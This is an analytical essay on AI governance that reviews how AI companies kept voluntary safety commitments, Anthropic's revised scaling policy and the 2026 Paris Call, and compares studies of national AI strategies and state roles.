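In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The government set no penalties and created no body to check on progress.

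Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

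The scores vary in a way that partly supports the argument from reputation. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten firms. These six probably have the most public attention to lose. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, and 11 companies had no public evidence of any of the promised protections for model weights. The average for weight security was about 17%. (The article also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

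The companies' average score of 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images means little, because half of them made no models that produce either and Wang and colleagues gave them credit anyway. A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a firm may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge, but it does show that the public could not verify nearly half of what they had promised, which is a serious problem for an argument that relies on public judgement.

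Companies made more demanding commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies, including three from China, agreed to define what levels of risk they would treat as intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels, and to publish a safety framework explaining their approach. By late 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework.

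A published framework may still commit a firm to very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall does not come from a lack of known methods. Low scores are still unsurprising when a young industry is held to the standards of much older ones. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to say when a firm has broken a commitment.

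These scores measure only the text of the promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and argues that outside reviewers should check. Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. Anthropic says that it often cannot tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, that the political climate has turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone.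 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It does not treat the goals as hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for instance, records that the company met a goal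 for testing its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early.

Even so, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying a model in breach of a pause commitment would have attracted heavy scrutiny, more than Anthropic will face if it admits high risk in a report while defending deployment. The argument from reputation therefore has a gap, because a company can reduce the public penalty for breaking a promise by withdrawing the promise first. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which include a similar promise to hold back.

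Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down even though no promise required it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay followed weeks of criticism. A coalition had declared Anthropic unsafe, and more than 100 protesters had gathered at its offices on the day its shares began trading.

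The timing fits the view that reputation matters, although Amodei called the delay proactive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not punish the company for caution. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and earlier that month the company had a very successful stock market listing even though it had dropped its pause commitment.

Amodei's proposals show how much competition limits voluntary restraint. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself but is willing to accept the much longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. Amodei, who defends the Race to the Top, now asks for legislation as well.

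### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made further promises on 9 November 2026, when the French president hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose the abilities and known risks of their models and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all parties agree to work on shared methods of evaluation and on warnings about serious incidents.

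Part of the declaration goes beyond self-regulation, because the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. That would be co-regulation if governments wrote the standards into law or approved industry's own, but the declaration does not create any standards or sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement. The declaration is weaker on when a company must stop than the Seoul commitments of two years earlier, which asked each company to set its own limit. Google and Meta, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign in Paris, and neither did the United States or China.

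Even the number of signatories and the exact wording depend on the source. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and says that the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, giving nine countries and nine companies. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification".

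## What public responsibility for AI means

Public responsibility for AI is the degree to which a government takes it on itself to foresee and shape the social effects of AI. A government can spend heavily on AI without taking on any of this responsibility. For example, a welfare ministry acting as an entrepreneurial state might pay for software that flags suspicious benefit claims, but never find out how many honest claimants the software accuses or give them a way to object. A government with almost no AI budget could still find out how many qualified applicants are rejected by hiring software that local firms buy from abroad, and give those applicants a way to object.

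Djeffal and colleagues treat responsibility and the state's role as separate questions. They see reasons why an entrepreneurial state might steer AI towards social goals, but also why it might neglect the harms in order to advance the technology.

### Three stances and four features

Djeffal and colleagues use four features to distinguish government stances on responsibility for AI. A government that defers responsibility does not mention it. Under technology assessment, experts study a technology's likely effects, and the government leaves the response to the ordinary political process. Under responsible research and innovation (RRI), the government continuously tries to steer the technology towards chosen values, from research to use, and involves the people affected.

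| Feature | What a coder looks for | Deferral | Technology assessment | RRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Specific measures | None | Issue raised, no specific measures | Specific measures |
| Safeguarding | Protection of rights, freedoms and legitimate interests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Participation | An effective part for those affected | No | No | Yes |
| Proactiveness | Use of AI to realise social values | No | No | Yes |

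No strategy in their sample defers responsibility completely, but individual passages do. In its 2017 AI plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017), the Chinese government encourages companies to develop smart glasses and watches, but that passage doesn't mention the people these devices might record. Elsewhere in the plan, the government comes closer to technology assessment, with research into AI's near-term effects on employment and long-term effects on social ethics. It moves from study to implementation by promising to retrain workers whose repetitive jobs AI takes over.

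Djeffal and colleagues give examples of the other features. They class Luxembourg's proposal for new regulation of data marketplaces, which aims to increase legal certainty and transparency, as safeguarding. Their examples of participation are Norway's plan to create public debate through organisations and a Czech measure that focuses on employers and employees. They class South Korea's aim of using AI to improve city life and make construction safer and more productive as proactive.

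A government can do a lot of safeguarding and little that is proactive, or the reverse. A privacy rule for a shopping app is safeguarding, because it protects a value while the app does something else. An app that warns asthma patients about smog is proactive, because its purpose is to serve a social value.

The scheme has no obvious place for a law that fines the makers of biased hiring software. Such a law is too specific to count as technology assessment, but it need not involve participation or use AI to realise a value, as full RRI would. Djeffal and colleagues classed 311 measures as RRI but found only 130 proactive ones, so a measure evidently did not need all four features to count, and "RRI" in their results seems to mean something looser than the full ideal.

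### From technology assessment to RRI

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972, largely because its members felt that the president had much better scientific advice than they did. The office was meant to give legislators early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms. In a 1976 article that Djeffal and colleagues quote, Brooks wrote that assessors forecast the range of possible consequences and politicians choose among the policies. Many other OECD countries later set up similar bodies.

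The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 during a wider effort to shrink government. Its opponents argued mainly that other agencies did the same work. Critics also complained that reports could take 18 months or more, and some Republicans thought the office biased, especially on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress did not repeal the law that established the office, and later directed its audit agency to take up technology assessment. That agency completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019.

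As the office closed, Houghton (1995) praised its analysis as objective and thorough in *In Memoriam*, a tribute in the Congressional Record. Others doubted that such objectivity was possible. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that the office's work obscured the value judgements involved in any assessment. Someone who assesses hiring software, for instance, must decide whether to measure the cost of each hire, the error rate or the experience of rejected applicants. Experts have no special authority to decide which of these matters most.

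The Congressional Research Service also cites the complaint that the office never learned to draw on the informed views of laypeople. One former employee called the charge that it lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, said participation by organised stakeholder groups was a basic principle of the office but admitted that it could fall short of a fair balance. The two sides may have meant different things by participation. Trade unions and industry associations can send representatives to a workshop, but people who do not yet know that a technology will affect them have no one to represent them there.

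In Europe, responsible research and innovation (RRI) grew out of a loss of public trust in science after food scares such as BSE ("mad cow disease") and the dispute over genetically modified crops. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), in *An unfinished journey?*, recall that governments and industry had not involved the public enough in decisions about those crops, and that officials wanted to avoid the same mistake with nanotechnology. In May 2011 the European Commission held a workshop in Brussels to define the term, which few of the delegates had heard before.

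The same year, von Schomberg, who worked at the Commission, proposed a definition of RRI that many later writers adopted. In RRI, innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive to each other" so that innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. RRI goes beyond studying risks, because people outside the laboratory help decide which problems researchers should work on. The Commission set aside €462 million for its science and society programme under Horizon 2020, its research programme up to 2020, and funded about 150 RRI projects.

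### The case against RRI

Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues support responsible innovation, but acknowledge in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that it "lacks definition and clarity" in both concept and practice. Critics have called responsible research and innovation (RRI) an empty signifier, old wine in new bottles and a passing fad.

The Commission made the idea more concrete by dividing it into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access and governance. It later dropped governance as too hard to implement. The keys largely matched topics that the Commission's programme already covered. Officials could measure them, but a project could do well on open access without asking whether anyone wanted the technology. Owen and colleagues, early advocates of RRI, regard the keys as a retreat from its original aims. They also found that RRI projects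 often ran alongside the main technical research and left no lasting culture of RRI. The charge that RRI was a fad also has some support, since RRI is much less visible in the Commission's research programme for 2021–2027, although citizen involvement remains one of its objectives.

The Commission supported public involvement on democratic grounds, but it also wanted people to accept new technologies because it thought Europe's competitiveness depended on them. If officials have already decided that a technology will go ahead, a public dialogue can become a way of persuading people to accept it. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible research and innovation*, warned against using responsible innovation to speed up policy goals that were already set.

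One clear advantage of technology assessment over RRI is that it leaves the final choice to elected politicians. A citizens' panel has no electoral mandate, and its members may not resemble the people the technology affects. Owen and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between direct participation and elected representation is unsettled.

### Liability, information control and ethical regulation

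Legal liability determines who has to pay compensation or face punishment after AI causes harm, usually a particular person or company. Public responsibility falls on the government and includes effects for which no court would hold anyone liable, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs. A government could make software companies liable for every injury and still never study those effects.

Public responsibility for AI is easy to confuse with legal liability because the word "responsibility" is used for both. In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government calls for research on civil and criminal responsibility for AI, which is a matter of liability. A researcher who searched strategies for the word "responsibility" would find such passages along with promises to protect the public.

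State control of information can also look like public responsibility, because governments justify both as protection from harm. The Chinese plan has a section on "public opinion guidance", under which the media should help make the healthy development of AI a consensus throughout society. Participation instead requires information to flow from the people affected to the officials who decide. A government that publicises AI's benefits and discourages complaints may learn less about the harms.

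Ethical regulation means that a public authority writes values into binding rules, as China did in its trial measures of April 2026. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), organisations that work on AI must set up ethics committees. Those without an adequate committee must send projects that may pose ethical risks to an outside review centre. Reviewers consider well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. They normally have 30 days to approve a project, require changes or reject it. Projects on a government list also need a second review by experts whom the authorities select.

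A company that adopted the same values in its own code would be regulating itself. Binding rules on AI can have little to do with ethics. Djeffal and colleagues class immigration laws to attract skilled workers as direct regulation, so a count of direct regulation is a poor measure of ethical regulation. A government can also take responsibility without regulating anyone, for example by paying for retraining.

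### Whose ethics?

An agency that writes "fairness" into a rule usually gains some power to decide what is fair. The values in the Chinese measures sound uncontroversial. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness. Geopolitechs describes the review criteria as broadly similar to the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act.

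But under the earlier draft, reviewers were to confirm that AI would not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order", according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final version, at least in translation, refers to risks to "public order". The draft also covered systems able to "channel social consciousness", according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. That phrase could apply to a disinformation campaign or to a popular forum for critics of the government. A reviewer who answers to that government has an obvious reason to treat the forum as the greater risk.

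Democracies have a similar problem. The delegates at the 2011 workshop in Brussels declared that RRI should demonstrate "shared European values", but most of them were academics and science policy officials. An elected parliament has a better claim to speak for a society because voters can replace it, though a majority can still use the law to impose its morals on a minority. Owen and colleagues now ask whether RRI should always seek consensus or also allow open disagreement.

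Much depends on whether people who reject the official definition can challenge it before someone independent. Under the Chinese measures, a developer who objects to a decision on its application appeals to the same committee or centre that made it. The procedure gives no appeal to the people on whom the developer will use the system.

### Hard cases

Djeffal and colleagues count ethics councils as institutions, so a council with no powers can add to a government's total even if ministers never read its advice. This is a weakness in the count, but a council without formal power can still be useful. The Office of Technology Assessment could not block anything, and one critic claimed that Congress often ignored its reports, but its work helped to shape laws on energy, the environment and health care. A purely advisory council does much the same job, so it fits technology assessment better than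 RRI. Formal power brings other problems. China's ethics committees can reject a project, but many belong to the organisation that proposed it, even though the rules require them to work independently.

Participation requires that those affected take part effectively, so a public consultation whose results the government ignores does not qualify. It also fails von Schomberg's requirement of mutual responsiveness. But a government can consider the public's advice and still reject it. The best evidence that it considered the advice is a published reply that gives reasons, or a change between the draft and the final policy. A strategy that only announces a consultation can't contain either. Norway's promise of public debate therefore shows only an intention to involve people, and a coder who relies on such promises will tend to overstate participation.

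The Chinese plan's early-warning programmes for pollution and energy use are harder to judge. Djeffal and colleagues cite them as proactive. This is reasonable, because clean air is a public good and the state has since built systems of this kind. *AI Brings Disruptive Changes to Environmental Monitoring in China, Ministry Official Says* (Ma, 2026) describes a warning platform for fine particles and ozone, and reports that 72-hour air quality forecasts are now more than 75% accurate. The figures come from the environment ministry, which has an interest in good results, but they suggest the government took the goal seriously.

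Almost any public use of AI could count as proactive on the same grounds. The plan lists the pollution programmes under "social governance", together with AI for courts and city management. The next passage promotes biometric identification and AI products for the police in the name of public safety. If a stated public purpose is enough, a surveillance network counts as proactive just as a smog forecast does. The feature also overlaps with the entrepreneurial role, since a state that builds AI for its own services can nearly always name a social benefit.

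Environmental monitoring can put people at risk of unfair treatment. Ma reports that Chinese regulators use AI to detect illegal emissions from heavy vehicles and fraud in vehicle inspections, and that the ministry puts its accuracy at over 70%. At that level mistakes are likely to be common, so drivers need a way to contest them. The pollution programme is a fair example of proactiveness, but it would be good evidence of RRI only if drivers could contest mistakes and residents had some say in what the state monitors.

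## What the text of strategies shows about state roles

The four state roles are ideal types. Djeffal and colleagues checked how closely real governments fit them, using strategies from 22 countries and the EU that date from before the end of 2020. The researchers and a team of trained assistants read every strategy and identified 1,829 measures. For each measure, they recorded by hand what kind of policy instrument it used and whether it referred to responsibility. The results show what governments planned before the EU proposed its AI Act and before ChatGPT reached the public.

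### What the strategies propose

Public investment, for example in AI infrastructure or in programmes for education and health, makes up 44% of the instruments governments proposed, compared with 8% for direct regulation.

| Kind of instrument | Number | Average per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Public investment | 816 | 35 |
| Data collection and monitoring | 187 | 8 |
| Direct regulation | 158 | 7 |
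| Networks | 154 | 7 |
| Plans and guidelines | 146 | 6 |
| Institutions | 144 | 6 |
| Financial incentives | 125 | 5 |
| Public outreach | 82 | 4 |
| Certificates and labels | 63 | 3 |

These figures add up to 1,875, more than the number of measures, because one measure can contain several instruments.

China's strategy has the most instruments (219), followed by Japan's (164), Hungary's (135) and South Korea's (114). France and Sweden have 21 each, and Austria has 10. Djeffal and colleagues treat the total as a sign of how active a government is, as earlier researchers did for energy policy. They were surprised by the low totals for Austria and Sweden, which are usually considered active states, and by the totals above 100 for Hungary, the Czech Republic and Cyprus, which rank low in comparisons of digital progress.

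Such a total gives every instrument the same weight, whether it is a national research programme or a hackathon. Djeffal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later research should examine which instruments come with more commitment and resources. Their coders also had to decide where one measure ends and the next begins, and the article gives no figure for how often two coders agreed.

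### How a fuzzy-set score works

The researchers used fuzzy sets to compare the strategies with the four roles. A country can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside), rather than being simply inside or outside as with an ordinary set. At 0.5, it is as much outside as inside.

Suppose a role has three expected features: many industry networks, many quality labels and little direct regulation. An invented country scores 0.9 for "many networks", 0.7 for "many labels" and 0.4 for "much direct regulation", so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for "little direct regulation". A strict researcher would rate the country's fit with the role at 0.6, the lowest of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, on the view that a country fits a role only as well as its weakest feature. A more lenient researcher would use the average, 0.73.

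The choice of method can decide whether a country fits a role. If the country had scored 0.9 for "much direct regulation", its score for "little direct regulation" would be 0.1. The strict method would then give it 0.1 for the role, far outside, but the lenient method would give it 0.57, just inside.

Djeffal and colleagues give the details of their calculation in an online appendix. In the article, they call a score of 0.70 or more a strong resemblance, 0.55 to 0.69 a weak but stable one, and 0.51 to 0.54 an unstable one.

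| Country | Entrepreneurial | Market-oriented | Regulatory | Self-regulation-promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Japan | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Indonesia | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| France | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Russia | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| United States | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

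Indonesia scores 0.90 as a regulatory state, the highest score in the sample. China and Germany combine the entrepreneurial and regulatory roles, while Japan combines the entrepreneurial role with self-regulation. The United States fits the market-oriented and self-regulation-promoting roles about equally, but neither strongly.

### Active and restrained states

Thirteen strategies score above 0.5 for the entrepreneurial state role and thirteen for the regulatory role, including ten that score above 0.5 for both. Eight score above 0.5 for the market-oriented role and nine for the self-regulation-promoting role. Djeffal and colleagues count six strategies that score above 0.5 for both of these last two roles, but seven do in their published scores. Only Indonesia, Denmark, Portugal and the EU fit a single role.

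The researchers conclude that the main divide is between governments that act and governments that hold back. They had also expected a divide between promoting AI and controlling its risks, but it turned out to matter less. Most governments in the sample planned to do both, which contradicts a common view in public debate that a government has to choose between encouraging a new technology and regulating it.

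The evidence for the active group is much stronger than for the restrained one. Nine strategies reach 0.70 as entrepreneurial and six as regulatory. No strategy reaches 0.70 as market-oriented, and only Sweden's reaches it as self-regulation-promoting. Some overlap between the two restrained roles was also likely because the scheme assigns them a similar mix of instruments.

### Short documents

Sweden, Austria and France have the fewest instruments in the sample and three of the four highest scores for self-regulation. France is the most unusual case because direct regulation and formal institutions are both prominent in its strategy, while a state that promotes self-regulation should use few of either.

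The document's length could explain this. Djeffal and colleagues define the roles by high and low numbers of instruments. If a quarter of France's 21 instruments were direct regulation, it would have about five, which is a large share but still below the average of seven. A strategy with 21 instruments also cannot reach the average of 35 public investments, so counting them will always suggest a government that seldom invests.

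A hypothetical strategy with no instruments would still meet two of the four expectations for a market-oriented state, one of the four for a regulatory state, and four of the six for a self-regulation-promoting state. It would meet none of the four for an entrepreneurial state, because all four are for high numbers. The table below shows how this strategy and one with high numbers of every instrument would score if a score were the average across the expectations.

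| Strategy | Entrepreneurial | Market-oriented | Regulatory | Self-regulation-promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (imaginary) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Austria, 10 instruments | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| France, 21 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Sweden, 21 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| High on everything (imaginary) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| China, 219 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

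Austria's scores are within 0.03 of those an empty document would get. The article does not give the formula, so averaging is a guess, but the match is unlikely to be chance. Scores based on shares of the text would also be unlikely to match this closely, because public investment takes up an especially large share of Austria's strategy and should have raised its entrepreneurial score well above 0.03.

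These three countries were probably classed as restrained states because their strategy documents are short. Their scores cannot distinguish a government that chose to leave AI to industry from one that published a brief plan. Djeffal and colleagues come close to this point in a note advising readers to keep in mind that a strategy with few instruments may be close to no strategy.

Scores depend on the mix of instruments as well as the length of the list. Japan has the second-longest list but scores 0.62 on self-regulation and only 0.30 as a regulatory state, so its mix must be quite different from China's. It is therefore safer to compare long strategies with each other than with short ones. Using shares instead of counts would remove the effect of length but make the scores of short strategies very unstable, since each of Austria's ten instruments would be worth ten percentage points.

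The same doubt applies to the main finding. Seven of the eight expectations for the two active roles are for high numbers, while six of the ten for the two restrained roles are for low numbers. Long strategies will therefore tend to look active and short ones restrained. The finding still supports the narrower claim that governments with long plans usually promise both to promote AI and to control it, which is good evidence against the idea that they must choose between the two.

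### Responsibility and state roles

Djeffal and colleagues found a reference to responsibility in 400 of the 1,829 measures, or 21.9%. Safeguarding measures are the most common type (12.7% of all measures), followed by proactive measures, which use AI to serve a social value (7.1%), and measures that involve the people affected (4.7%).

Germany and Lithuania have the largest shares of measures that mention responsibility (42.9% in Lithuania). Russia, Estonia, Hungary, Cyprus, Indonesia and Japan are below average. These groups do not match the state roles. Indonesia, the clearest regulatory state in the sample, rarely mentions responsibility, while Lithuania mentions it often even though its strategy leans towards self-regulation. Participation is almost absent from the Chinese, Estonian, Japanese, Russian and Swedish strategies, which have little else in common.

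The researchers had expected closer links, for example that market-oriented states would leave responsibility aside and that regulatory states would take on a lot of it. In absolute numbers, entrepreneurial and regulatory states did have more responsibility measures, and states that promote self-regulation had fewer. When the researchers compared shares instead, nearly all of these correlations disappeared, leaving only the one between the entrepreneurial role and proactive measures.

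Differences in length could again explain the link between active state roles and responsibility. Suppose one strategy has 200 measures, 40 of them on responsibility, and another has 20 measures, 4 of them on responsibility. The first has ten times as many responsibility measures, but both governments gave the subject a fifth of their plan. If longer strategies also score higher on the active roles, absolute numbers will show a link even where governments give responsibility equal attention, so shares are a better test.

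Djeffal and colleagues conclude that responsibility is a separate matter that does not belong to any one role. This is plausible, but 23 strategies are too few to rule out a connection. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate link could easily be missed. The surviving correlation, between entrepreneurial states and social values, is also weak evidence of a special tie. The two ideas overlap, and testing four roles against six measures of responsibility gives 24 pairs, of which about one would be significant by chance.

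### How governments describe themselves

Djeffal and colleagues studied government plans, so even a perfect count would not show whether governments carried them out. They also warn that the American scores may reflect how the United States likes to see itself. Later policy can also differ from a plan. The EU scored only 0.51 as a regulatory state, but it proposed the AI Act a few months after the researchers stopped collecting data.

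The "self-regulation" label may mislead for another reason in Russia's case. The researchers cite work that says state-owned companies played a large part in making the Russian strategy, and they note that such companies have taken part in self-regulation before. Russia's score of 0.68 for self-regulation could therefore reflect rules written by state-owned firms rather than a smaller role for the government.

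Radu's *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* looks more closely at who wrote the strategies, comparing 12 that governments had released by February 2019. People from industry often had a leading part. A Facebook executive contributed to a British plan, a former head of Nokia worked with the team that drafted Finland's, and the South Korean committee in charge had 25 members from the private sector and five from the government. When such a strategy favours light rules, it may reflect the companies' preference as much as the ministry's.

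Radu used keywords to find relevant passages, then read them in context. All the strategies except the Chinese and American ones emphasised ethical principles, and Radu found that governments generally put ethics ahead of binding rules. Governments also gave themselves large roles, such as first buyer of new technology in the United Arab Emirates or guardian of technological sovereignty in Germany. But they were vague about how they would carry out these roles and how they would divide tasks with industry. Radu calls this vagueness "functional indetermination" and thinks governments chose it to keep their options open.

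The French strategy shows why a strategy's text can be hard to code. It describes state involvement in AI for banking and insurance as undesirable because private firms already lead there. But it also calls for public authorities to set up digital platforms in various sectors before a dominant private company can take most of the value. A coder could read the first passage as describing a market-oriented state and the second as describing an entrepreneurial one.

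The two studies seem to disagree about regulation. Radu saw very few limits on AI in any of the strategies, "from China to Germany", while Djeffal and colleagues score both countries as regulatory states. This is partly because fuzzy-set scores of this kind are relative, so a strategy can contain more regulation than average and still contain little. Institutions also raise the regulatory score, and many of the new ones were advisory councils whose duties Radu found unclear. Radu's reading is the better guide to how much these governments intended to restrict AI in 2019, while the scores are more useful for ranking them, at least among the longer strategies.

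### What newer strategies have in common

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the emphasis on promotion has continued. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compares strategies from 25 countries, issued between January 2018 and June 2025, on eight dimensions that include regulation, public funding and skills. The dominant approach is still to encourage innovation, with the state helping to build an AI industry and using AI in its own services. Most governments stress research and computing capacity and rely mainly on partnerships with companies to pay for them. They differ more on incentives such as subsidies and tax credits, which some use widely and others barely mention.

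Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies by hand. They first read the documents to build a list of goals, approaches and principles, then read them again and marked each item as present or absent, copying out the passage that supported each decision.

| What the strategy contains | Strategies out of 74 |
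|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| A focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Of 74 governments, 68 promise ethical AI, so the promise is almost useless for telling one kind of state from another. Commitments to laws, consultations and human rights are rarer and distinguish governments much better. Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of ethics washing when governments promise ethical AI without making these other commitments. The figures support their concern, although a government that leaves human rights out of its AI strategy may protect them through older laws.

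Marking each item as present or absent, rather than counting instruments, keeps a long list of research grants from dominating the results. But it gives a passing sentence the same weight as a funded programme, and a long document still has more chances to mention each item. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies that were not in English, and they give no figure for agreement between coders. They also conclude that strategies have grown more alike over time, but this claim is less secure because they add up the codes by year of publication. As they acknowledge, 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017, so the totals partly reflect the number of documents from each year.

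Faveri and Bhasin also find that national strategies in Africa follow the African Union's continental strategy closely, more so than European ones follow the European Commission's. They suggest that governments with little capacity may use the regional text as a foundation. A coder who infers such a state's role from its national strategy may therefore be describing the choices of the continental strategy's drafters.

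### Four clusters and three blocs

*How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article by Antoine and Chalmers, tests whether national AI strategies follow the familiar American, European and Chinese models, in which case texts from each camp should resemble one another. It uses data from x.Machina, a platform the two co-founded that maps AI governance. They scored the latest strategy of each of 56 countries on how much it dealt with eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not depend on particular keywords, so two strategies can score as similar even if they use different vocabulary. They then used a clustering method to group countries with similar profiles.

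| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | Canada, France, Germany, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Bangladesh, Brazil, Denmark, Sweden |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, Estonia, India, Japan, Peru, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

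None of the four clusters matches a bloc. EU members appear in all of them, the United States shares a cluster with Britain and Bangladesh, and China shares one with India and Japan. Antoine and Chalmers argue that the three models confuse how a country should govern AI with what it wants AI to achieve. "European regulation" describes a way of governing AI, while "American innovation" describes a goal.

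This is a convincing account of what strategies emphasise. Antoine and Chalmers also say the three models will mislead anyone trying to predict regulation, but their data cover strategies rather than laws. Bradford's models also concern whose interests come first, which theme scores do not measure. Germany and Saudi Arabia, for example, may write about ethics to a similar extent but give very different people the power to decide what is ethical.

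The clusters also depend on the choice of document. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the Action Plan of July 2025. They note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and narrower text, would put the country elsewhere on the map. A country's cluster can therefore change within a year even if its government's position has not. The article does not report whether three or five clusters would have fitted the data as well as four.

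The clusters only partly match the earlier scores. Austria, Sweden and the United States are together in both studies, on the restrained side in the first and in the growth-oriented cluster in the second. China and Japan, both strongly entrepreneurial, are also together in both. But France and Germany, which had almost opposite scores in 2020, now share a cluster. Cyprus, which had 101 instruments in the first study, is now in the cluster that barely covers any theme. Some of these changes may come from newer documents. Others probably come from the method, since a detailed list of 101 measures can still include little about the eight themes.

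Researchers at George Mason University found that national AI policies did group by familiar regions and clusters. They used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because whether blocs appear depends partly on what researchers measure. Neighbouring countries may share vocabulary and local concerns, which a topic model will pick up, and still divide their attention differently among eight fixed themes.

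### Coding by machine

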